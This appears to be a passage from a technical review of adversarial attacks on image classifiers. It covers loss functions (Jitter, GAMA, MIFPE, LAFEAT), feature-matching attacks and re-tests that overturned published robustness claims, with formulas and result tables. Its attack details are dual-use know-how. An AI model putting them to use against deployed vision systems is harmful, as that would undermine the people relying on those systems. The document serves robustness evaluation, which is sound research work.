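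On six other CIFAR-10 defences, ODI lowered robust accuracy by 0.84 to 16.97 points compared with the same number of ordinary steps. The largest drop moved one defence from third place to last, and the top two also changed places. Poor starting points can therefore overstate each defence's robustness and distort comparisons between defences.

### Jitter

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, use a fixed reference, the vector $Y$ that has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Their Jitter attack pushes a rescaled, noisy output away from it:

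$$L = \Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{10\,z}{\max_i|z_i|}\Big)-Y+n\,\Big\|_2$$

where $n$ is random noise drawn afresh at every step. The rescaling is meant to help with networks whose logits are too large and with those whose logits are so close together that the probabilities barely change. Unlike DLR, Jitter is still sensitive to a constant added to all the logits.

Unlike cross-entropy, this distance also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. If the true class has probability 0.40, the distance without noise is 0.85 when one wrong class has the remaining 0.60, but 0.63 when nine share it equally. Concentrating the probability on one wrong class helps to produce an error, but the distance is not always larger for errors. With the probabilities of versions A and B in Robey's ten-class counterexample, it is 0.94 for the harmless version and 0.72 for the error,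 so the attack would still choose the harmless version.

The noise changes the weight of each class from step to step, so the attack targets more classes. Adding the noise to cross-entropy did not help. After the first success, Jitter divides the loss by the size of the perturbation and keeps only smaller perturbations that still succeed. This makes the perturbations smaller without affecting robust accuracy.

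The distance contributed very little on the one network where Schwinn and colleagues added the components in turn, a defence based on manifold regularisation whose logits were all close to zero:

| Attack, 100 steps of APGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Distance from the true label on rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| The same distance with noise | 7.54% |

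Rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 34.05 points, noise lowered it by 10.59 points, and replacing cross-entropy with the distance lowered it by 0.16 points. However, using the distance made the noise useful.

Schwinn and colleagues compared Jitter with cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on 19 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps of APGD for each. Jitter was the strongest on all 19. Its median gain was 2.4 points over cross-entropy and 0.5 over the best of the three other losses. They chose Jitter's noise level for each network from five values, using a batch of 100 images, which added about 1% to the running time. The other losses had nothing to tune, so this may have given Jitter a slight advantage.

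More computation helped Jitter on some networks. On the MMA network, Jitter reduced accuracy to 47.85% with one run of 100 steps and to 43.62% with five runs of 200 steps. DLR reduced it only to 50.19% with five runs of 200 steps. Jitter keeps the noisy distance as its objective throughout a run, whereas GAMA switches to a margin.

### GAMA, Jitter and newer losses

Seven of the CIFAR-10 networks appear in both the GAMA and Jitter studies, with a budget of 8/255 and a single run of 100 steps. The two studies' results for APGD with cross-entropy differ by at most 0.13 points on these networks, so their results are reasonably comparable.

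| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Jitter | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data, WRN-28-10 | 61.73% | 60.08% | 59.81% |
| MART, WRN-28-10 | 61.82% | 57.58% | 57.19% |
| HYDRA, WRN-28-10 | 59.61% | 57.66% | 57.51% |
| Pre-training, WRN-28-10 | 57.15% | 55.94% | 55.24% |
| Early stopping, WRN-34-20 | 56.89% | 54.36% | 53.77% |
| Standard adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 51.77% | 51.08% | 50.04% |
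| Fast adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 45.83% | 44.49% | 43.85% |

GAMA was stronger than Jitter on every network, by 0.15 to 1.04 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because GAMA used PGD with its own step sizes and starting noise while Jitter used APGD. The result is still consistent with the expectation that an attack works better when it ends with a margin loss.

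MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and Xu, does at least as well without measuring any distance. On the last network in the table it left 43.57% accuracy, also with 100 steps. It was stronger than Jitter by 0.82 points on the network trained with YOPO and by 0.63 points on the one trained with hypersphere embedding.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare these output-distance attacks directly with current margin attacks. Yu and colleagues included none of them in their 2025 comparison of losses. The main comparison by Xie and colleagues includes GAMA's probability margin without the distance term, but it omits Jitter and any loss that matches a guide's output.

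## Attacks on intermediate features

All the attacks described so far compute their loss from the network's final scores or probabilities. An attack can also compute its loss from intermediate features, so that the gradient skips the later layers. This helps if those layers make the gradient flat or misleading. But the prediction still depends on them, so a large change in the features may not cause an error.

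### Imitating a guide image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a barely visible change can give an image nearly the same features as an image of another class. Their attack takes a source image $x$, a guide image $x_g$ and a layer $l$, and solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \delta$$

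where $\phi_l$ gives the features at layer $l$ and $\delta$ is the perturbation budget. The objective contains no class labels. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the attacker chooses a guide image and a layer instead of a target class.

Sabour and colleagues ran most of their tests on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, usually with a budget of 10/255. They took 100 random pairs of images and altered the source image in each pair to match the guide image's 4,096 features in the last hidden layer. CaffeNet never assigned the altered image to its source's class, and in 95% of cases it predicted the guide's class. On five other networks, the figure was between 97% and 100%.

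The choice of layer made a large difference. The table shows how much of the original feature distance between source and guide remained, on average, after the attack. Sabour and colleagues also attacked copies of CaffeNet with random weights, and the table includes the version with orthogonal weights.

| Layer matched | Weights | Budget 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
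| Second convolutional layer | trained | 79% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Second convolutional layer | random | 89% | 78% | 71% | 58% |
| Last hidden layer | trained | 32% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Last hidden layer | random | 34% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The attack matched the last hidden layer equally well in trained and untrained networks, so the weakness may come from the architecture rather than from what the network learned. The attack also had to recompute its gradient as the image changed. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, at least 80% of the feature distance remained.

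The altered images had features that looked normal for the guide's class. In 71% of cases on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of other images. Feature matching also left fewer traces of the source than an attack that aims only at a wrong label. The source and the altered image shared 12% of their active units in the last hidden layer after feature matching, compared with 39% after the other attack. Feature matching can therefore help an attack evade a detector that inspects hidden layers, just as logit mimicry helps it evade one that inspects the output.

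*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports a related weakness in standard networks. Modifying one image to minimise its feature distance to another easily produces pairs of images that look completely different but have similar features.

These results show that features are easy to manipulate in undefended networks, but not that feature matching finds more errors than other attacks, because an ordinary attack on the output also breaks such networks easily. Feature matching sometimes failed even on undefended networks. On some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. On a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, matching the last hidden layer often stalled, while matching the logits was easy.

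### LOTS and the Feature Disruptive Attack

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a more general form of feature matching called layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), which minimises the Euclidean distance between the image's features and a target vector $t$. The attacker can set $t$ to the features of a guide image or to any other values, such as an average over several images. The quick version of LOTS computes one gradient and searches along its direction, while the iterative version takes repeated steps and produces less visible changes. LOTS needs no class scores, so it also applies to systems that compare features directly, such as many face recognition systems.

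The Feature Disruptive Attack, which Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu introduced in *FDA* (2019), needs neither a guide nor a target vector. At each position in a layer, it compares every feature value with the average over the layer's channels. It treats values above the average as support for the current prediction, and tries to weaken them while strengthening the rest. With $\phi_l^{+}$ for the values above average and $\phi_l^{-}$ for the others, the attack maximises

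$$\sum_l \Big(\log\|\phi_l^{-}(x')\|_2-\log\|\phi_l^{+}(x')\|_2\Big)$$

over several layers at once. This scrambles the features without steering them towards any particular class. A guide gives the search a destination that the network is known to assign to another class, but the image may be unable to get close to it within the budget. Disruption avoids that problem, but it has the same weakness as moving the output away from its original value: the features can change a great deal while the true class keeps the highest score.

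### From feature distance to misclassification

At the last hidden layer, the link between features and logits is simple. With features $r$, final weights $W$ and biases $b$, the logits are $z = Wr+b$, and the lead of class $c$ over the true class $y$ is

$$z_c-z_y=(w_c-w_y)^{\top}r+b_c-b_y$$

where $w_c$ and $w_y$ are the rows of $W$ for the two classes. Suppose class $c$ leads by $m$ in the guide's output, and the altered image's features differ from the guide's by $e$. The altered image's lead is then at least $m-\|w_c-w_y\|_2\|e\|_2$, so the network misclassifies the image once

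$$\|e\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|w_c-w_y\|_2}$$

For example, if the guide's lead is 6 and the two weight vectors are 2 apart, any feature distance below 3 guarantees an error. The argument is the same as for matching logits, except that the final weights determine how close the match has to be.

The distance also counts many differences that don't affect the prediction. A WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10 has 640 features in its last hidden layer but only ten logits. The differences between logits depend on at most nine independent directions in the feature space, so changes along the other 631 don't affect the prediction. A matching attack uses part of its budget to reduce differences in all 640 directions, whereas a margin loss pushes only along $w_c-w_y$.

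At earlier layers, distance says even less about the logits because later processing can undo a change or amplify it. Suppose the next layer computes $\max(0,\ 10(u-v))$ from two features that start at $u=1$ and $v=2$:

| Change | Distance moved | Next layer's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Raise $u$ by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Raise $u$ by 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Raise both by 5 | 7.07 | 0 |

The largest movement has no effect, while a much smaller one changes the next layer's value by 5. Multiplying together the largest possible amplification at each later layer still bounds the change in the logits, but this bound grows quickly and is usually too loose to be useful.

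When the loss is computed at an earlier layer, the gradient passes through less of the network on its way back to the pixels and avoids any later layers that would distort it, but the loss is less closely connected to the final answer. An attacker has to balance these effects when choosing a layer.

### How adversarial training limits the available movement

For a small perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in the maximum norm, the largest change an attacker can make to a single feature $\phi_i$ is approximately

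$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\phi_i\|_1$$

which is the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all the colour values. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a gradient of size 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 can then change the feature by about 0.96. If training reduces each gradient to a tenth of its size, the same budget changes the feature by only 0.096.

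The formula may also explain some of Sabour and colleagues' failures on small images. CaffeNet takes 154,587 colour values as input, about fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 network, so small contributions from each value can add up to a larger change.

Adversarial training reduces how much a perturbation within the budget can change the output. It can do this by making the features less sensitive to the pixels, which limits how far an attacker can move the features. It can also make the later layers less sensitive to the movement that remains. A perturbation may therefore still move some hidden features even when the output barely changes.

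*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) finds that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable to perturbations even though the networks are robust at the input. Under the usual threat model, this vulnerability matters only if a permitted change to the pixels can produce the harmful change in the features. The paper's Latent Attack uses this weakness to perturb the image, but it performed comparably to PGD, so exploiting the hidden layers did not produce a clearly stronger test.

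*Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that, in an adversarially trained network, the matrix of similarities between different images' features was more compact for unaltered images than for adversarial ones. Perturbations therefore still disturbed the relations between features after adversarial training.

Smaller feature movements hurt matching attacks more than margin attacks. Seguin and colleagues found that adversarial training produces small logit gaps. If the guide's lead is also small, the altered image's features must come very close to the guide's before the bound guarantees an error. Small gaps help a margin attack, which only has to overcome the true class's lead on the original image.

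### How LAFEAT combines features with the output

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses features without a guide image. It trains small classifiers on the hidden layers and uses them to find feature changes that make the true class less likely. This avoids wasting effort on feature differences unrelated to the class.

The attacker first freezes the network and attaches a classifier to each residual block, a group of layers whose input the network adds to its output. The new classifier averages each channel over all positions in the image and applies one linear layer:

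$$h_l(x)=\mathrm{pool}(\phi_l(x))\,A_l+b_l$$

The attacker trains $A_l$ and $b_l$ with ordinary cross-entropy on the training images until the loss stops improving, while keeping the defended network's parameters fixed.

In a preliminary test on seven defences with high reported robustness under PGD, Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against one hidden classifier at a time and ignored the network's real output. Perturbations that fooled a hidden classifier on an early block often fooled the full network too. Ma and colleagues had found imbalanced gradients in three of these defences, Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Sense. The hidden classifiers skip the final layers and use ordinary training labels, which may have let the attack avoid that imbalance.

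The full attack uses one hidden classifier together with the real output. Let $\Delta=z_y-z_m$ be the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class in the output, and let $\Delta_l$ be the corresponding lead in the hidden classifier. With a weight $w$ on the hidden classifier, LAFEAT maximises

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}\left((1-w)\frac{z}{\Delta}+w\frac{h_l}{\Delta_l},\ y\right)$$

Dividing each set of logits by the true class's lead puts the two sets on a similar scale. If the true class led by 8 in the output and by 0.5 in the hidden classifier, an equal mixture without this step would depend mainly on the output. Although the paper describes the method as a weighted sum of losses, its algorithm mixes the rescaled logits first and then applies a single cross-entropy loss.

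With $w=0$, LAFEAT's loss is the same as MIFPE, which Yu and Xu published separately two years later. LAFEAT is therefore still a strong output attack without its hidden classifier.

At each step, the attack checks the predictions of both the network and the hidden classifier. It stops if the network's prediction is wrong. If only the hidden classifier is wrong, the attack sets $w$ to zero for that step, because fooling the hidden classifier further may not help change the network's prediction.

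LAFEAT's step size at iteration $i$ of $I$ is $2\epsilon(1-i/I)$. With a budget of 8 levels and 100 iterations, it starts at 16 levels, falls to 8 halfway through and ends at 0.16. LAFEAT uses the same momentum as APGD.

The attacker repeats the run with several values of $w$, starting near 0.5, because the best value varies between defences. In the strongest version, if the untargeted runs fail, the attacker repeats the search with each wrong class as a target.

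To choose a layer, the attacker can pair each hidden classifier with the output at equal weight and keep the layer that gives the strongest attack. On most defences this was the second-to-last residual block, so an attacker can often skip the search. On polytope conformity loss, a defence that trains the hidden features of different classes to stay apart, it was the sixth block from the end.

### Results against PGD and AutoAttack

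Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The main version used six values of $w$, 100 steps per run and all nine target classes, for a total of up to 6,000 steps per image. A larger version used up to 100,000 steps per image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for seven of the defences.

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, 6,000 steps | LAFEAT, 100,000 steps |
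|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.26 | 60.04 | 59.97 | 59.94 |
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.98 | 52.94 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.44 | 43.41 | 43.29 | 43.27 |
| Neural level sets | 79.83 | 40.22 | 39.81 | 39.77 |
| Adv-Interp | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.24 | 35.14 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 | 11.09 |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

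(The PGD figures for fast adversarial training and the last two rows are identical to those the defenders reported, so Yu and colleagues may have copied them.)

LAFEAT was stronger than AutoAttack on all 20 defences, but the median difference was only 0.13 points. The largest difference, 2.26 points, was on the stylized adversarial defence. AutoAttack had already shown that this defence was weak by reducing the network's accuracy from the reported 78.68% to 13.42%. On four CIFAR-100 defences, LAFEAT improved on AutoAttack by 0.07 to 0.17 points.

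The gap between LAFEAT and PGD is much larger, but the two attacks differ in several ways at once. PGD used cross-entropy, a constant step of 2 levels and a single run, while LAFEAT used another loss, a decreasing step size, several weights and every target class.

The same caution applies to a test on networks pruned with HYDRA, which sets a large share of their weights to zero. Robust accuracy under LAFEAT was 3.26 points below the reported value for the unpruned network and 4.57 points below it for the network with 99% of its weights set to zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that attacks that ignore hidden features may overestimate the robustness of compressed networks. But the reported values came from PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, so the gap may have widened because of differences in the loss or the schedule rather than the use of hidden features.

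### How much the features contribute

One LAFEAT experiment isolates the features more directly. Yu and colleagues trained two WRN-32-10 networks with standard adversarial training. They also attached classifiers to the hidden layers of one network and trained these on adversarial examples along with the output. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The LAFEAT runs were untargeted and used 100 steps and ten values of $w$.

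| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | LAFEAT without features | LAFEAT with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 79.56 | 47.06 | 41.21 | 41.05 |
| Also trained on hidden classifiers | 83.53 | 47.17 | 41.50 | 41.26 |

On the standard network, LAFEAT without features lowered robust accuracy by 5.85 points more than PGD did, and adding features lowered it by another 0.16 points. The loss, the step sizes and any repeated runs therefore accounted for 97% of the improvement over PGD. The paper does not report whether the version without features was also run ten times, so some of the 0.16 points may come from repeated runs rather than from the features.

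Training the hidden classifiers did not make the feature attack less useful. Adding features to the attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.24 points on the second network, slightly more than on the first. The second network had higher robust accuracy under every attack, but by at most 0.29 points. Each figure comes from a single trained network.

Yu and colleagues also tested every combination of LAFEAT's four main components on 14 defences and counted how often each version beat AutoAttack:

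| Components added to PGD | Defences on which it beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 14 |
| Rescaled loss | 0 of 14 |
| Decreasing step size | 1 of 14 |
| Multiple targets | 2 of 14 |
| Hidden features | 4 of 14 |
| All except hidden features | 9 of 14 |
| All four | 14 of 14 |

This count makes the features look more important than the previous experiment did. The LAFEAT paper concludes that adding features always affected accuracy more than any other available choice. However, its "hidden features" component included the search over $w$, so adding it also gave the attack more runs. The count also gives narrow and large wins equal weight. LAFEAT and AutoAttack differed by less than 0.2 points on most of the 20 networks, so a gain as small as 0.16 points could turn several narrow losses into wins.

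Yu and Xu's MIFPE results give another comparison on five of the same networks. They come from a single untargeted run with a similar schedule and no hidden features.

| Network | AutoAttack | PGD with MIFPE, 100 steps | LAFEAT, 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.74% | 53.85% | 53.68% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 53.22% | 52.98% |
| YOPO | 44.83% | 45.19% | 44.73% |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.41% | 43.57% | 43.29% |
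| Neural level sets | 40.22% | 40.06% | 39.81% |

LAFEAT was only 0.17 to 0.46 points stronger than a single run with MIFPE, although it added hidden features, five more weights and nine targets and could take 60 times as many steps. The features therefore cannot have contributed more than a small fraction of a point on these networks. The exception is the network trained with MMA, where the MIFPE run left 47.24% accuracy and LAFEAT left 39.84%. AutoAttack left 40.21% there without using hidden features, so targeted runs probably explain most of the difference.

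### Cost and speed

Yu and colleagues count up to 6,000 forward passes per image for LAFEAT and 8,300 for AutoAttack. Counting only forward passes favours LAFEAT, which also needs a backward pass at every step, while 5,000 of AutoAttack's forward passes belong to Square Attack, which needs none. If every other forward pass comes with one backward pass, the totals are about 12,000 passes for LAFEAT and 11,600 for AutoAttack. The hidden classifiers add at most 0.008% to the computation in each step, but the attacker also has to train them once for each network.

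On four defences, Yu and colleagues compared ten untargeted LAFEAT runs of 100 steps with ten runs of APGD using DLR, and with 1,000 steps of PGD. LAFEAT was stronger than both and often orders of magnitude faster, needing far fewer steps to find the same number of errors. The other attacks used different losses and schedules, so this experiment does not show how much of the speedup came from using intermediate features.

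Speed matters because standard tests can take days. According to *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), AutoAttack needs about 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 graphics processor for the top two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. Attacks can also save time without using hidden features. The Probability Margin Attack nearly matches AutoAttack with a single run that uses only the network's output.

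*LAFIT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2024) develops the approach further as an efficient and reliable way to evaluate defences. It extends the attack beyond the maximum norm and again combines hidden features with a loss that normalises the logits. To measure what the features add, a tester would still have to compare LAFIT with the same attack at $w=0$, keeping the loss, schedule and number of runs fixed.

### A generative classifier

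The clearest case for matching hidden features comes from a defence with an unusual final stage. A generative classifier models what the images of each class look like, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable class:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}$$

The defence estimated these probabilities with a learned generative model. For CIFAR-10, it modelled the features that a VGG network, a standard image classifier, extracted from the pixels, rather than the pixels directly. An attack on the final class scores therefore had to send its gradient through the generative model and then the VGG network.

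In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of several defences, including this one. They first tried to minimise a Kullback-Leibler divergence directly, but this failed. They then chose an unaltered image of another class as a guide and changed the input until its decoded logits matched the guide's. This attack succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images.

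The failed and successful attacks targeted the same network, so the defence seemed resistant because the first attack's objective was hard to optimise. The guide gave the second attack a complete set of target values that the defence was already known to assign to another class.

Matching the guide's VGG features was simpler still. The generative model receives only these features, so an altered image with nearly the same features as the guide should get nearly the same class scores. The attacker can therefore use gradients from the VGG network alone. This is Sabour and colleagues' attack, applied at the point where the defence begins.

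The shortcut works only if the attacker can move the VGG features far enough within the budget. If the feature extractor is adversarially trained, the attacker might be unable to match the guide's features, and that failure would not show that the generative model was robust.

A loss on intermediate features avoids an obstacle only if the obstacle comes after those features. In the generative classifier, the part that made optimisation difficult came after the VGG features, so a loss on those features avoided it. If a defence rounds the pixels or adds heavy noise before the first layer, the gradient of a feature loss has to pass through the same obstacle as the gradient of cross-entropy, so the attacker needs a better way to estimate the gradient through the input stage.

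## What stronger attacks did to published robustness claims

Researchers have retested dozens of published defences with stronger attacks. Some networks that had seemed to classify most attacked images correctly got almost none right, while others lost only a few percentage points of accuracy. Some of the large drops came from using a new loss. In other cases the original loss was good enough once the attack had more steps or restarts, and a few defences failed only against an attack designed for how they compute their answers.

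### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training. For each training image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the training loss includes

$$\lambda\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training asks the network to give both images the same class. Logit pairing asks it to give them the same logits.

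Kannan and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. They tried several attacks, but none took more than 10 steps or moved a colour value by more than 2 levels per step. These attacks could therefore move a value by at most 20 levels. The permitted range is 32 levels wide, so a run that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. Each attack also aimed at one particular wrong class, as Athalye and colleagues had advised, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap two similar breeds of dog.

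Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, retested a network the defenders had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 was alone enough to lower its accuracy significantly. They then ran standard PGD, with no new loss, for up to 1,000 steps towards random target classes. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. An untargeted version of the same attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

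But the two headline figures may not come from the same network. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images, moving each image along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. With logit pairing, the loss was sometimes lower close to the original image and bumpier than on an undefended network. PGD therefore needed more steps, but it still succeeded. At the full budget, both networks had roughly zero accuracy.

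They suggest that the training procedure may be partly to blame. Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbations that raise the loss as far as possible. Kannan and colleagues trained partly on unaltered images and aimed their perturbations at particular wrong classes, so the network did not learn from the worst changes an attacker could make.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two defences that require less computation because they need no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both worked best when training also added random noise to the images.

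In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of these defences and attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, or 76.5 levels. The small steps were 2.55 levels and the large steps were 50.

| Training | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
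|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, no other adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The attack maximised cross-entropy throughout. Taking more and larger steps removed about half of the apparent robustness of the two low-compute defences, and restarts removed most of the rest. This took a lot of compute, up to two million gradient steps per image.

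Restarts mattered so much because a gradient attack can get stuck in local maxima of the loss, and Mosbach and colleagues found many of these around the images. They recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual images, and on some images only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. If, for example, one start in a thousand works, a single run fails 99.9% of the time, but the probability that 10,000 independent runs all fail is only about 0.005%.

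The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, an attack with 100 runs of 400 steps lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7% and that of clean logit pairing from 2.8% to zero. Adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the better of two networks that used adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage was real robustness or another effect of the distorted loss surface.

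A weak test could also reverse the ranking of two defences. On Tiny ImageNet, one of the released logit-pairing networks had 31.8% accuracy under 10 steps of targeted PGD, compared with 25.5% for a network with adversarial training. After 100 runs of 400 steps, their accuracies were 3.6% and 16.3%, respectively.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, made a stronger claim for the cheap methods. They reported that these could replace adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with about 50% robust accuracy against about 47%. Their argument starts from an estimate of the budget an attacker needs to turn class $y$ into class $i$:

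$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y-z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

The numerator is the true class's lead, and the denominator measures how fast a change to the pixels can reduce it. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both, but shrinks the denominator more, so the estimated budget rises. Combining label smoothing or logit squeezing with random noise also shrank the denominator.

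The estimate would be exact if the logits were linear functions of the pixels. On a bumpy loss surface, it can be very wrong because the gradient may be small at the original image but large a short distance away.

Their experiments also show that changing the loss does not always expose a weak defence. On an MNIST network with logit squeezing, PGD with 40 steps left accuracy at 72.44% using cross-entropy and 72.39% using the logit margin. Mosbach and colleagues used the same nominal squeezing strength and noise level for the network whose accuracy they reduced to 5.0%. A tester who saw similar results from the two losses might have concluded that the attack was strong enough, when it mainly lacked restarts. The re-evaluation does not cover Shafahi and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks, but it gives good reason to doubt the figure reported for them.

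### The AutoAttack survey of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which its developers had obtained using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, so small differences may be partly due to which images were used.

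APGD on cross-entropy alone lowered the published figure on 21 of the 49 networks, and targeted APGD on the DLR loss lowered it on 45. A better optimiser alone would therefore have corrected many of the published figures at least partly, but using the new loss and separate targets showed that many more were too high.

The 25 CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 budget fall into two groups. In the first group of 16, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 15 networks by less than 6 points and did not lower that of the other one. In the second group of nine, it lowered reported accuracy by between 11.5 and 40 points. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four networks from each group.

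| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 59.53 |
| Early stopping | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.42 |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.21 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Adv-Interp | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
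| Bilateral | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 26.93 |
| Polytope conformity loss | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

Feature scattering, which Ma and colleagues call FeaScatter, is a form of adversarial training. It chooses its training perturbations without using the labels, by moving the features of a whole batch of images away from those of the unaltered batch. APGD on cross-entropy left 64.42% accuracy, more than the defence's developers had reported, so it would have seemed to confirm their claim. Untargeted APGD on the DLR loss left 48.96%, and targeting nine classes in turn left 37.29%. Nothing in these attacks was specific to feature scattering. The untargeted DLR attack had five restarts and the cross-entropy attack only one run, which may account for some of the drop between those two results.

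Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy on this network to 59.12%, lower than the gradient attack on cross-entropy did. Ma and colleagues had not seen this warning sign when they tested the same defence with a weaker gradient-free attack.

With polytope conformity loss, the optimiser made most of the difference. APGD lowered the accuracy from the reported 32.32% to 8.16% on cross-entropy alone.

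These corrections changed how the defences ranked. According to the original papers, Adv-Interp was 6 points more robust than training with extra unlabelled data. Under AutoAttack it was 23 points less robust, and nearly 8 points behind the standard adversarial training it was supposed to improve on.

Most of the 16 networks in the first group use some version of adversarial training, and their scores held up because cross-entropy attacks had already found most of their errors. But adversarial training did not guarantee an accurate claim on every dataset. The robust accuracy of an early-stopped CIFAR-100 network fell by about a third, from 28.1% to 18.95%, and that of an ImageNet network fell from 33.38% to 27.6%.

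Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on networks with random components. In three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at every step to counter the randomness. The other six tests were on versions of one defence whose randomness had little influence, so they didn't average gradients there. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of the nine tests. Untargeted APGD was stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR in every test, although DLR was the better loss against deterministic defences.

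### Attacks designed for one defence

Adaptive tests were rare in papers on new defences in 2017, but nearly every such paper included one by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made the claims reliable. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented all of them with techniques that were already well known. The generative classifier from the previous section was one of the thirteen. The table shows six others, all tested on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255 for all of them except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

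| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | larger steps, more steps and restarts, then a second attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removal of unstable operations, margin loss, targets and restarts |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | 24% | under 0.5% | distance to each wrong class's centre as the loss |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | gradient through the defence's mixing step |
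| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | gradient averaged over the defence's randomness |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | gradient averaged over nearby images |

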